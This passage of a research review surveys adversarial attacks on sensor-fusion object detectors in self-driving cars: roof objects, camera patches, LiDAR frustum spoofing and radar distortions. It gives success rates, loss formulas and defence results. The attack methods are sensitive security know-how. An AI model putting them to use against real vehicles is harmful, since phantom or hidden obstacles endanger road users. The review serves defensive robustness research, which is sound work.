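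The 66% figure probably overstates how well the best defence works, because the team did not redesign the attack to get around the smoothing. Other researchers had already shown on images that attackers who know about such defences can bypass them.

Cao and colleagues also suggested adding radar, or placing more cameras and LiDARs elsewhere on the car, but noted that an object's shape affects radar too. Khan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues in which objects interfered with LiDAR, camera and radar at the same time, so adding a third type of sensor does not guarantee protection.

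Cao and colleagues' attack needed full white-box access to the models. It targeted only rule-based fusion, although the team argued that the same formula would work for learned fusion if $L_a$ used the fused model's confidence. Nobody tested a full-size object on a real car with both sensors.

### Learned fusion and the importance of colour

Learned fusion might resist attacks better, since it can use evidence too weak for either model alone. Two other teams tested this in early 2021. Both put an object on the roof of a car to hide the whole car, and optimised the object's colours as well as its shape. Each team used the same object on every car in the dataset, whereas Cao and colleagues had optimised a separate object for each scene.

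In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked MMF, a detector that projects image features into 3D and merges them with LiDAR features. They used two datasets, KITTI and the larger XENITH, which contains daytime recordings from North American cities. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) attacked another learned-fusion detector, EPNet, which attaches image features directly to the LiDAR points.

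Abdelfattah and colleagues also attacked a cascaded detector, Frustum-PointNet, which uses the sensors one after the other. An image model first draws a 2D box around each car. The software extends that box into a wedge of 3D space, and a second network looks for the car among the LiDAR points in the wedge. If the image model misses the car, the second network never receives the car's LiDAR points.

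The table gives the share of previously detected cars that each detector lost.

| What the attack optimised | MMF, KITTI | MMF, XENITH | EPNet, KITTI | Frustum-PointNet, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random object or grey sphere) | 6% | 5% | 5% | 24% |
| Effect on LiDAR only | 8% | 10% | 6% | 34% |
| Effect on image only | 26% | 43% | 49% | 43% |
| Both | 33% | 43% | 63% | 56% |

Changing only the object's effect on the LiDAR had almost no effect on either learned-fusion detector. Nearly all of the damage came through the image. In the EPNet test, the image-only attack left the object a sphere and changed only its colouring, which hid almost half the cars.

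For comparison, Tu and colleagues also tested a LiDAR-only detector. A roof object designed for it hid 32% of cars on KITTI and 24% on XENITH. Adding the camera therefore made shape attacks far weaker, but gave the attacker a second sensor to target. On KITTI the two effects roughly cancelled out, and on XENITH the two-sensor detector was easier to fool than the LiDAR-only one.

Frustum-PointNet, by contrast, lost a quarter of the cars even when the object on the roof was a plain grey sphere. Abdelfattah and colleagues attribute this to its training on narrow wedges that contain little besides the car, which means the second network was not trained to handle objects on or around one. That network also treats every wedge as containing a car and always returns a box. Both studies counted a car as lost unless the predicted box overlapped the true one by more than 0.7, so many of these losses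 are probably displaced boxes. *Towards Universal Physical Attacks On Cascaded Camera-Lidar 3D Object Detection Models* (2021) reports the same weakness. An object that affected only the point cloud reduced the detector's precision in bird's-eye view by nearly 45%.

These attacks were white-box too. Tu and colleagues tested transfer by using the object made for one dataset against the detector for the other. The overall success rate, which counts both hidden cars and phantoms, fell from 50% to 17% on XENITH and from 35% to 18% on KITTI.

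### Phantoms far behind the object

The roof object sometimes made MMF detect cars that did not exist, often far behind the object. In the image, a roof object 10 metres away can appear next to a wall 50 metres away. MMF gives each LiDAR point the image features at the matching pixel, so the roof object's strong features can also be attached to points on the distant wall.

Tu and colleagues identify two reasons for the spill. Each feature in an image network depends on a patch of pixels, so an object influences features beyond its own edge. Also, a camera captures the scene in an instant while a spinning LiDAR takes a fraction of a second to complete a rotation, so their data don't line up exactly when the car is moving. The phantoms were less common than the missed cars, appearing in 4% of attacks on KITTI and 12% on XENITH.

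Phantoms were also harder to prevent. Tu and colleagues retrained MMF on attacked scenes and added layers that smooth out noise in the image features. On XENITH, the share of hidden cars fell from 43% to under 4%, but the phantom rate fell only from 12% to 8%. The detector's normal precision dropped by less than one percentage point. JPEG compression left the share of hidden cars at 43% but lowered the phantom rate to 9%, more than half of retraining's improvement. Retraining was far more effective here than in Cao and colleagues' tests, although Tu and colleagues warn that it may not work against kinds of attack that the training didn't include.

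### Cao's method against newer detectors

If attacks on learned fusion depend mainly on colour, an attack that changes only shape should work poorly. Cui, Tan and colleagues tested this in *AdvMTO* (November 2026) by adapting MSF-ADV to attack two learned-fusion detectors, DeepInteraction (2022) and BEVFusion (2023). They inserted traffic cones into nuScenes recordings and counted an attack as successful when it lowered the detector's score for a cone from at least 0.3 to below 0.3.

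The adapted method succeeded 73% of the time against DeepInteraction and only 3% against BEVFusion, whose average score for the cone hardly changed. MSF-ADV may be able to do better against BEVFusion, because Cui and colleagues used a single shape for all scenes. But 3% is far below the 91% to 100% that Cao and colleagues reported for rule-based fusion.

Their own method, AdvMTO, represents the cone as many small coloured discs. It can change the discs' colours and move them in or out from the surface by up to 10 centimetres, five times the limit per axis that Cao and colleagues used.

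| Attack | DeepInteraction | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| MSF-ADV, adapted (shape) | 73% | 3% |
| AdvMTO, colour only | 100% | 23% |
| AdvMTO, shape only | 34% | 60% |
| AdvMTO, colour and shape | 100% | 81% |

The 2021 finding that the image is the weak point holds for DeepInteraction but not for BEVFusion. Cui and colleagues tested this by giving each detector attacked data from one sensor and clean data from the other. For DeepInteraction, the attacked image cut the average score from 0.54 to 0.05, and the attacked scan cut it to 0.37. For BEVFusion, the attacked image cut the score only from 0.44 to 0.37, while the attacked scan cut it to 0.24. The two networks evidently learned to weight the sensors differently. An attacker who doesn't know the weighting would do best to change both colour and shape.

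Cui and colleagues also found a problem with how most of these studies insert objects. Many newer detectors combine the current LiDAR scan with several earlier ones, nine in BEVFusion's case. A real cone would appear in all of them, each time from a slightly different position. BEVFusion's average score for an unaltered cone was 0.33 when the cone was added only to the current scan, compared with 0.44 when it was simulated properly in every scan. Tests that edit a single scan can therefore understate how well a detector recognises normal objects, which gives a misleading baseline for measuring the attack.

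The attack on BEVFusion also seems to weaken at short range. For a cone optimised to work from several angles, the detector's average score rose from 0.17 at 10 metres to 0.35 at 5 metres, which is above the cut-off.

### An attack that needs only the detectors' scores

All the attacks so far used the models' internals. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) attacked a camera detector, YOLOv10x, together with a learned-fusion detector, MambaFusion, using only the boxes and scores that the two returned.

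The adversarial object is a computer-generated pedestrian. A language model controls it through two short pieces of text, one for shape (such as "with a bag in hand") and one for appearance. In each round, the language model adds, replaces or removes a phrase. An image generator draws the resulting figure from several sides, and another program turns the drawings into a 3D object. The attack then inserts the figure into a camera image and a simulated LiDAR scan at four angles and runs both detectors on the results. The language model keeps the edit if the total loss falls and otherwise goes back to the previous text.

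The loss for an object is

$$L = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{v}\left[\max(s_C(v) - \theta_C,\, 0) + \max(s_F(v) - \theta_F,\, 0)\right] + \alpha L_{\text{nat}} + \beta L_{\text{view}}$$

where $s_C(v)$ and $s_F(v)$ are the camera and fusion detectors' scores for the figure at angle $v$, and $\theta_C$ and $\theta_F$ are the cut-offs below which each detector discards a box. A score below the cut-off adds nothing, so the search spends its effort on whichever detector still reports the figure. $L_{\text{nat}}$ grows as the figure becomes less like a pedestrian in size and shape, and $L_{\text{view}}$ grows if the attack works at some angles but not others. With 100 rounds, four angles and two detectors, each attack uses about 800 detector runs.

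| What guided the search | Camera detector missed | Fusion detector missed | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search (ordinary generated pedestrian) | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Random edits | 14% | 35% | 14% |
| Camera detector's scores | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| Fusion detector's scores | 15% | 87% | 14% |
| Both detectors' scores | 68% | 96% | 64% |

The fusion detector already missed 20% of the ordinary figures, so its 96% rate overstates the effect of the attack. MambaFusion may have trouble with generated pedestrians and simulated LiDAR points. The joint rate of 64% is more convincing, because only 1% of the ordinary figures were missed by both detectors.

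Fooling one detector did little to fool the other. A search that used only the camera detector's scores hid the figure from that detector 78% of the time but barely affected the fusion detector, which also uses camera images. Oddly, a search guided by both sets of scores fooled the fusion detector more often than one guided by the fusion scores alone. This may be because appearances that confuse the camera detector also help fool the fusion detector, or because 100 rounds are too few for the searches to settle.

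The language model itself may not add much. A simple method that always took the edit with the best immediate improvement reached 61% with the same number of detector runs, three percentage points less than the language model. That difference is smaller than the variation between frames. The language model's advantage was a little clearer early on, when it reached 37% after 200 runs and the simple method reached 32%.

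In a comparison with earlier attacks, Li and colleagues report that both detectors missed Cao and colleagues' object only 20.9% of the time. They warn that the attacks are not directly comparable, because several assume white-box access or a different kind of target. Cao and colleagues designed their method to fool a LiDAR model and a camera model by shape alone, and had no reason to expect it to work on MambaFusion. Published success rates for the method range from 3% to 100%, which reflects differences between detectors and test set-ups more than which attack is best.

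Li and colleagues used only ten nuScenes scenes, with five frames from each, placed the figure 5 to 15 metres ahead, and optimised a separate figure for every frame. Without further changes, the figures still evaded both detectors 54% of the time when the team replaced YOLOv10x with another camera detector, and 59% of the time on KITTI. When the team replaced MambaFusion with BEVFusion, both detectors missed the figure 66% of the time, and BEVFusion, counted on its own, missed it 99% of the time. (Cui and colleagues attacked a different network that is also called BEVFusion.) Li and colleagues don't report how many ordinary figures the replacement detectors missed, so it isn't clear how many of these misses are due to the attack transferring and how many to the detectors' own difficulty with generated pedestrians.

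Agent-OBJ weakens the white-box requirement but still requires some access. Someone at the roadside can't query a passing car for its confidence scores 800 times, so an attacker would need a copy of the car's software to practise on. The transfer results suggest that a similar system might sometimes work instead.

None of these studies drove a real car with both sensors toward a full-size adversarial object. Tu, Abdelfattah, Li and their colleagues all used digital objects in recorded scenes, and Cui and colleagues leave manufacturing and real sensors to future work. The only physical evidence is still the cube and the miniature cone from 2021.

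## Can an attack on one sensor defeat a system that uses two?

Few attackers could alter the data from both sensors at once. A printed pattern changes only the camera image, and a laser spoofer changes only the LiDAR scan. In rule-based fusion, the rules determine whether a wrong result from one sensor affects the combined result, but researchers have to attack a learned fusion network to find out whether it does.

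### Changing only the image

Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, attacked AVOD, a learned-fusion detector with one of the best KITTI scores among open-source models at the time. AVOD takes in the image and the point cloud together, then works in two stages. The first proposes boxes that might contain an object, and the second gives each box a class and a score. The team altered only the image and left the LiDAR data unchanged. They avoided cascaded detectors such as Frustum-PointNet because any attack that fools the image model in those also fools the whole system.

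To hide an object, the attack looks for a change $\delta$ to the image $w$ that minimises

$$L = \sum_{b \in B} C(w + \delta, b) + \epsilon\, \lVert \delta \rVert_2$$

Here $B$ is the set of candidate boxes around the object, and $C$ is the detector's confidence in box $b$. The second term keeps the change small, and $\epsilon$ sets that term's weight.

But the attacker doesn't know $B$. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box around each object and deletes other boxes that overlap it too much. Park and colleagues assumed that the attacker could neither alter this step nor see the boxes it deletes.

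Their solution was a greedy attack that lowers one box's score at a time. Suppose a car has three candidate boxes, with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and the clean-up step leaves only the first visible. The attack lowers the first score until it falls below 0.90. The clean-up step then keeps the second box instead, and the attack lowers that box's score next. It continues until no box around the car scores above the cut-off.

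To create a phantom, the attack raises scores instead of lowering them. It also has to make the first stage propose a box in the right place, since the second stage only scores boxes that the first stage proposes. The loss for phantoms therefore has a term for each stage and gives the first stage far more weight. A car could block many phantoms by discarding boxes that contain no LiDAR points. Park and colleagues assumed that this defence was in place, so every phantom's box had to contain some real points.

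The attacks were tested on 3,000 KITTI samples. The hiding attack succeeded on 94.17% of 10,920 vehicles and 97.11% of 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists. The phantom attack succeeded 89.1% of the time for vehicles and 91.33% for pedestrians and cyclists.

These attacks compute a new change for every image, which would require access to the camera's data. The team therefore also optimised a single patch to hide any vehicle it was pasted onto. They updated the patch on one image at a time and went through the whole set 25 times. The patch hid 64.03% of vehicles. Patches of random noise in the same places hid none, so covering part of the car wasn't enough to hide it. However, the team didn't print the patch, and they seem to have tested it on the same images they used to make it, so it might do worse on new cars.

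### How the less trusted sensor can veto a detection

Park and colleagues suspected that AVOD relied mainly on LiDAR. To check, they paired every image with every point cloud from 600 KITTI samples. Nearly all of the 360,000 pairs were mismatched, so the image might show an empty street while the point cloud contained three cars. AVOD still drew 91% of the boxes expected from the LiDAR data.

It is puzzling that a small change to the correct image made 94% of vehicles disappear, even though replacing the image with a photograph of a different street left 91% of the boxes in place.

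The explanation is probably that the swapped images were ordinary photographs, while the attack searched for the most harmful image it could find. For example, suppose a detector computes a box's score from one LiDAR feature $l$ and one image feature $c$:

$$s = 0.9\,l + 0.1\,c$$

The detector reports the box if the score $s$ is at least 0.5. For a clear view of a car, both features are 0.8, so the score is 0.8. If the camera feature $c$ always lies between 0 and 1 in ordinary photographs, swapping one photograph for another can lower the score only to 0.72, and the detector still reports the car. But an optimised image may push $c$ far outside its usual range. At $c = -3$ the score is 0.42, and the detector misses the car.

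Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, give the general version. If an attack changes one image feature by $\Delta$, each feature $c_i$ in the layer that combines the sensors becomes

$$c_i' = c_i + w_i\,\Delta$$

where $w_i$ is the weight that connects the two. A low weight reduces the damage, but the attacker can compensate with a larger $\Delta$. The attack has no effect only if the weights are zero.

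AVOD's reliance on LiDAR made phantoms harder to create, because the image had to outweigh a point cloud with no car in it. The typical phantom attack had to change each pixel more than four times as much as the typical hiding attack.

### The defences that Park and colleagues tried

The team retrained AVOD in four ways and attacked each version. The table gives the attack success rates for vehicles.

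| Training | Hiding | Phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94% | 89% |
| Images with added fog, snow and other distortions | 92% | 85% |
| MaxSSN loss | 87% | 81% |
| MaxSSN loss and LEL fusion layer | 80% | 39% |
| Adversarial training | 63% | 51% |

Preparing the detector for bad weather barely helped. Kim and Ghosh designed MaxSSN and LEL in 2019 to make fused networks tolerate noise in one sensor. Used together, they were the best defence against phantoms, but the hiding attack still succeeded against them 80% of the time. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, worked best against hiding. Adversarial training and the two MaxSSN versions all made AVOD less accurate on normal images, though Park and colleagues don't report by how much.

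The study tests one detector, AVOD, against a white-box attacker who edits pixels digitally. It includes no single-sensor detector for comparison, so it can't show whether AVOD would have been easier to fool without LiDAR.

### Is a fused detector safer than a single sensor?

Wang, Wu and Vorobeychik (2020) made this comparison in *Towards Robust Sensor Fusion in Visual Perception*. They added LiDAR to the image detector YOLOv3 in two ways. The early-fusion version receives the LiDAR's distance measurements as extra channels alongside each pixel's colours. The late-fusion version extracts features from each sensor with a separate network and combines them near the end. Both versions draw 2D boxes in the image.

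The white-box attack placed a patch over half of a car's bounding box in the camera image. In 66 KITTI scenes with a car directly ahead, the patch hid the car from the late-fusion detector 75% of the time and from the early-fusion detector 92% of the time. Late fusion resisted the patch better than camera-only YOLOv3 did, but early fusion gave no clear benefit. Attacks that shifted the car's LiDAR points never hid it from either fusion detector.

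The early-fusion detector resisted LiDAR attacks because it hardly used the LiDAR, so that last result is less reassuring than it sounds. Its average precision fell only from 0.607 to 0.606 when Wang and colleagues switched off the LiDAR, but it detected nothing when they switched off the camera.

A later version of the study, which added Waymo recordings, concluded that fused detectors are usually more robust than single-sensor ones when an attack affects one sensor. But it found early fusion more robust than late fusion before adversarial training, reversing the earlier ranking. Because the results are so sensitive to the set-up, designers can't safely rely on either ranking.

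Some of the attacks were also weaker than they could have been. In a related test, where networks only had to decide whether a car was ahead, attacking the image alone fooled one early-fusion model 64% of the time, while attacking both sensors fooled it only 53% of the time. An attacker with access to both can always leave the LiDAR data unchanged, so the search for attacks on both sensors must have missed better ones.

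Park and colleagues say the YOLOv3 models are not proper fusion models, and point out that AVOD has an average precision of 71.88, compared with 60.3 for the YOLOv3 models. This comparison isn't very meaningful, because AVOD's score is for 3D boxes and the other is for 2D boxes. The difference in task matters more than the difference in scores. A network can draw a 2D box from the image alone, so training does little to make it use LiDAR. A 3D box needs an accurate distance, which LiDAR provides directly.

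Another difference is that Wang and colleagues compared fusion with a single sensor, while Park and colleagues measured how often an attack on a fused detector works. Fusion can do better than one sensor and still fail against most attacks, as the 75% attack success rate against the late-fusion detector shows.

The studies largely agree about AVOD. In the later version of their study, Wang and colleagues found that it was vulnerable to attacks on either sensor, and more so to attacks on LiDAR. AVOD uses a view of the point cloud from above, which fully preserves the shift of each point, while the YOLOv3 models convert the points into a depth image, which smooths out some of the changes. Adversarial training against attacks on one of AVOD's sensors made it slightly more robust to those attacks but less robust to attacks on the other sensor. Training against both kinds of attack avoided this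 trade-off.

### Camera patches against newer detectors

AVOD dates from 2017 and uses one front camera. Cheng and colleagues attacked six detectors that were among the best on nuScenes in 2022. Most of them use all six of the dataset's cameras. The attack was white-box and changed only the images.

The team first worked out which parts of an image each detector is sensitive to. They let the attack replace any part of the image, but charged it for the area it used:

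$$\min_{p,\,M}\ L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{mask}}, \qquad x' = x \odot (1 - M) + p \odot M$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $p$ contains the replacement pixels, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $M$ gives each small area a value between 0 (the original image remains) and 1 (the replacement covers it completely). $L_{\text{adv}}$ grows with the detector's scores for the objects in the scene, and $L_{\text{mask}}$ grows with the values in the mask. The optimisation therefore keeps high mask values only where changing the image does the most to lower the scores.

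For four of the detectors, these areas were mainly on the objects. The other two, both named BEVFusion but developed by separate teams, were sensitive across the whole scene, including the road. Cheng and colleagues then optimised one patch to lie on the road and another to go on the back of a vehicle. They also attacked BEVFormer, a detector that uses only cameras.

| Detector | Average precision, without and with road patch | Score of target vehicle, without and with patch on it |
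|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

The road patch affected only the two BEVFusion detectors, but it made them miss objects it didn't touch, including pedestrians. The patch on the vehicle worked against every detector, bringing each one's average score for the vehicle below the cut-off of 0.3. The unaltered LiDAR data gave the fused detectors little protection. Their scores fell by 69% to 89%, compared with 90% for BEVFormer.

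Both BEVFusion models process images with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image. Most of the others use a convolutional network, which builds its features from small patches of the image. Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, and its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. This supports their explanation, but they don't report repeating the road attack on the retrained version.

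The results in the table come from very few scenes. The road patch was made for one junction where the recording car was waiting at a traffic light, and the vehicle patch for one vehicle. In each case, the team made the patch using the first half of the recording and tested it on the second half. Testing on the same scene may be why the vehicle patch did so much more damage to the BEVFusion models than the altered images in Cui and colleagues' 2026 tests, which lowered BEVFusion's score for a traffic cone only slightly. The road patch also worked only at short range. A larger version cut BEVFusion-PKU's average precision by 71% at 8.5 metres, but by only 9% at 9.5 metres and almost nothing at 10 metres.

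For a physical test, Cheng and colleagues printed the road patch and photographed it with three people standing near it. They put the photographs into nuScenes frames in which pedestrians stood in similar positions, and kept the original LiDAR data. BEVFusion-PKU's average score for the three people fell from 0.67 to 0.22. The camera side of this test is realistic, but no LiDAR scanned the photographed scene. They also did not test a complete driving system.

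### Cameras combined with radar

Some cars combine cameras with radar, which uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. Radar works well in darkness and fog but returns far fewer points than LiDAR. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested five camera-radar systems on nuScenes. Two of them, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three estimate the distance to each point in the image.

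They applied several kinds of blur and a lens distortion to the camera images. In the radar data, they changed the measured distances, added false points or removed real ones. The next table compares the strongest vertical motion blur with the largest distance error, 200%.

| System | Measure | Camera blurred | Radar distances wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Average precision | −25% | −4% |
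| CRN | Average precision | −25% | −8% |
| RC-PDA | Depth error | +175% | +21% |
| DORN | Depth error | +333% | +17% |
| Cam&mmWave | Depth error | +412% | +13% |

Removing 70% of the radar points had even less effect, lowering the two detectors' average precision by about 3%. Zhou and colleagues explain that these systems find objects mainly in the image, then keep only the radar points that match. This filters out many false points, but it also means the radar can't correct a bad image.

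They also write that even the weakest motion blur increased the depth error by 251%, but that figure is for Cam&mmWave alone. The increase was 48% for RC-PDA and 104% for DORN.

Blur and radar errors have no common scale, so the table doesn't prove that cameras are inherently the weaker sensor. The camera results may even understate the problem. The team altered only the front camera's images, and the detectors' scores levelled off at nearly the same value under most of the attacks, possibly because the detectors had lost almost everything in the front view while the other cameras kept working. None of the changes was optimised against the systems, so these tests measure how the systems cope with poor data rather than the worst an attacker could do.

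### False points in line with a real car

When an attacker can affect only the LiDAR, a false car in the point cloud normally has no counterpart in the image. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first tried patterns from Sun and colleagues (2020) that imitate a partly hidden car. These patterns often fool LiDAR-only detectors at close range, but they generally worked less than 5% of the time against three fused detectors, AVOD, Frustum-PointNet and Frustum-ConvNet. They worked better on a fourth, EPNet, but nearly 40% of EPNet's detections are false even without an attack.

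Fusion stopped the simple version of this attack. The team then placed the false points in line with a real car. They called this the frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space where an object could be, given its box in the image.

The geometry is simple. An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ appears in an image with a width in pixels of

$$u = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide at 20 metres spans 720 × 1.8 / 20 ≈ 65 pixels. At 40 metres, the same car would span only 32 pixels. False points for a car at 40 metres therefore fit easily inside the image box of the real car at 20 metres. A single camera doesn't measure distance, and a real car at 40 metres would be hidden behind the nearer one anyway, so its absence from the image proves nothing.

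The attacker doesn't need precise aim at 40 metres either. At that distance, the 65-pixel-wide box spans 3.6 metres, twice the width of the car.

The car's size in the image is one clue. A car at 40 metres would fill only a quarter of the box's area, so software that compared the sizes could notice the mismatch. But a car at 25 metres would fill 64% of the box, and a loose check might accept the false car.

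The attack can create a phantom object, hide the real car, or do both. Frustum-PointNet is designed to detect one object in each frustum, so if it selects the false points, it no longer reports the real car. In one example, a car 25 metres away had 238 real points. Adding 20 false points about 7 metres beyond the car made the detector place it there instead.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on KITTI scenes against seven detectors: the four fused ones above and the LiDAR-only PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR. For each real car, they added 2 to 200 false points, placed anywhere from 10 metres in front of the car to 30 metres behind it. On every detector, the attacks could create a phantom car for nearly 100% of real cars 15 to 40 metres away. On every detector except EPNet, they could hide half of the real cars at 35 metres.

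"Attackable" means that at least one combination of number and position worked. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is a different measure and could be much lower. An attacker who doesn't know the detector also doesn't know which combination to choose, and the team left it to later work to find out whether one combination would fool several detectors.

The frustum attack is black-box and requires only a rough idea of where a real object is. Randomly scattered points worked about as well as points in the shape of a car, and the average minimum number of points needed was usually below 20. Li and colleagues describe the attack as aimed mainly at systems that combine finished detections, but it also worked on AVOD and EPNet, which combine features.

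The eighth system was Apollo, which uses rule-based fusion. The team recorded a drive in a simulator, added false points between Apollo's car and the car ahead, and ran Apollo on the altered data. Its camera model still detected the real car, but its LiDAR model detected a nonexistent object much closer, and Apollo braked hard. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the greater weight Apollo gives to LiDAR.

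Software that checks LiDAR detections for physical consistency did not help much. One such check, CARLO, rejects an object if too many laser beams seem to pass through it. Between 92% and 100% of successful frustum attacks got past CARLO, depending on the detector. CARLO also gave attackers a way to hide real cars. False points behind a car make beams seem to pass through it, so CARLO can reject the car. With up to 200 false points, this removed cars 50 metres away in more than 40% of cases.

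The physical evidence is limited. Hallyburton and colleagues placed false points at chosen distances behind a car in the data from a VLP-16 LiDAR, but the LiDAR and the spoofer were both stationary. They didn't test sensors with timing randomisation. On such sensors, timing errors would move the false points along the beam. The points would stay in line with the real car but might be too spread out to look like a second car.

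### Which sensor dominates?

Knowing which sensor a system relies on most might show where it needs protection, but the answer varies a great deal. *LiteFusion* (2025) reports that BEVFusion's nuScenes detection score falls from 71.4% to 7.1% when the LiDAR points are missing, far below the score of a detector designed for cameras alone. The score combines average precision with errors in position, size and other properties.

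Training can reduce this dependence. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector whose developers randomly switched off a sensor during training. It keeps 87.9% of its normal score without cameras and 79.7% without LiDAR. (More than one detector has this name, so it may not be the one that Li and colleagues attacked.)

| System | More influential sensor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AVOD | LiDAR | 91% of boxes follow the LiDAR in mismatched pairs |
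| YOLOv3 with early fusion | Camera | Average precision of 0.606 without LiDAR, 0 without camera |
| BEVFusion | LiDAR | Score falls from 71.4% to 7.1% without LiDAR |
| MambaFusion | LiDAR, slightly | Keeps 79.7% of its score without LiDAR, 87.9% without cameras |
| RADIANT and CRN | Camera | Lose 25% when the front camera is blurred, at most 8% when radar distances are wrong |

Even within one system, the balance between camera and LiDAR depends on the object. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) labelled 400,000 objects from nuScenes, KITTI and Waymo according to which sensors detected them. The camera was the only sensor to detect 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks. Camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 metres, where designers usually expect LiDAR to do better. Detection relied more on LiDAR for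 objects behind the car than for those in front.

A sensor that adds little to a detector's normal accuracy can still be an effective target for an attacker. Cheng and colleagues list DeepInteraction's average precision on nuScenes as 0.692 with LiDAR alone and 0.699 with both sensors, so the cameras add almost nothing. Yet a patch visible only to the cameras lowered the detector's score for a vehicle by 83%.

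For the same reason, a system that copes well with a broken sensor may not cope with a manipulated one. An adversarial image gives the network strong evidence for the wrong answer, while a missing image gives it no information. Wang and colleagues randomly switched off sensors while training their car-or-no-car models. They write that this made the models more vulnerable to attack, but in their figures the success rate of the image attack rose for only one model, from 45% to 62%, and fell for the other three.

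Newer systems try to decide which sensor to trust while running. *SARFusion* (2026) describes a detector that chooses between camera, LiDAR and fused features for each object, and notes that many earlier methods handle only faults defined in advance. An attack makes this choice harder because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, an attacked sensor can produce a confident wrong answer. Disagreement between the sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. Yahia and colleagues give the example of a dark road, where LiDAR detects a real obstacle that the camera misses. A system that treated every such disagreement as a LiDAR attack would discard the obstacle.

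## Are newer and more accurate detectors harder to fool?

Many of the attacks described so far targeted detectors from 2017 to 2020, such as AVOD and PointPillars. Newer detectors score much higher on public driving datasets. If they were also harder to fool, the older attack results would matter less.

An early comparison gave little reason to expect newer and more accurate detectors to be harder to fool. For *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) ran white-box attacks on eight detectors using KITTI scans. The most accurate one, PDV, kept 62% of its average precision when the attack shifted points by up to 10 centimetres, while SECOND, a simpler design from 2018, kept 71%. When the attack deleted 2% of the points, PDV kept only 48%, the worst result of the eight. PDV uses the number of points in a box to adjust its confidence,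 which Zhang, Hou and Yuan suspect makes it sensitive to added and deleted points.

But a white-box ranking also depends on how well the attack suits each detector, and a detector can look robust just because its gradients are a poor guide for the attacker. SECOND averages the points in each cell, so all the points in a cell have the same gradient and the attack moves them all the same way. Points shifted to fool a different detector, PointRCNN, reduced SECOND to 50% of its normal precision, a larger drop than the attack aimed at SECOND itself caused.

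### How ATLAS simulates spoofing

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, June 2026) avoided this problem by giving every detector the same attacked scans. It simulates laser spoofing on 195 drives from Waymo Open, each about 20 seconds long. Each drive has six versions with a phantom car and six with points removed around a real vehicle, for a total of more than 460,000 point clouds. The attacks are black-box, though the simulated attacker knows how the LiDAR scans.

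Each drive alternates between 32 clean scans and 32 scheduled for attack, with each block lasting about 3.2 seconds. This schedule tests detectors that combine several scans both when an attack has just begun and when it has affected every scan they use.

The phantoms are copies of points that Waymo's sensors recorded from real cars. ATLAS adds 100 to 1,000 points per phantom, and each phantom either keeps pace with the self-driving car or stays at one spot on the road. To handle occlusion, ATLAS divides the sensor's view into about 2,650 horizontal directions and 64 laser beams. In each direction, it discards a false point that lies behind all the real ones and deletes any real points that lie behind a false one, except that in 1% of cases it keeps the nearest real point as a second echo.

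To hide a vehicle, ATLAS deletes points in a slice of the view centred on it. It deletes 97% to 100% of the points in slices 10 to 40 degrees wide and 90% in slices of 50 and 60 degrees, based on hardware tests by Sato and colleagues. Wide slices worked far less well on the XT32, so these rates don't hold for every LiDAR. The probability that the attack fires in a given scan depends on distance and comes from the same tests. ATLAS scores only the scans in which the attack fires.

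The simulation places the false points exactly, whereas timing randomisation on a newer sensor would scatter them. The phantom results therefore apply to a capable attacker and a sensor with predictable timing. Zhang, Panse and colleagues leave tests with real spoofing hardware to future work.

### More phantoms, fewer missed cars

The table lists the nine detectors from least to most accurate, measured by average precision on unaltered Waymo scans. The phantom column covers stationary phantoms of 500 to 1,000 points, the hardest setting.

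| Detector | Scans combined | Accuracy | Phantom reported | Vehicle missed, 20° slice | Vehicle missed, 60° slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (with cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
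| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The more accurate detectors missed fewer vehicles in the 60-degree setting but reported more phantoms. Zhang, Panse and colleagues ranked the detectors by resistance to each kind of attack, and the two rankings were nearly opposite ($R^2 = 0.87$).

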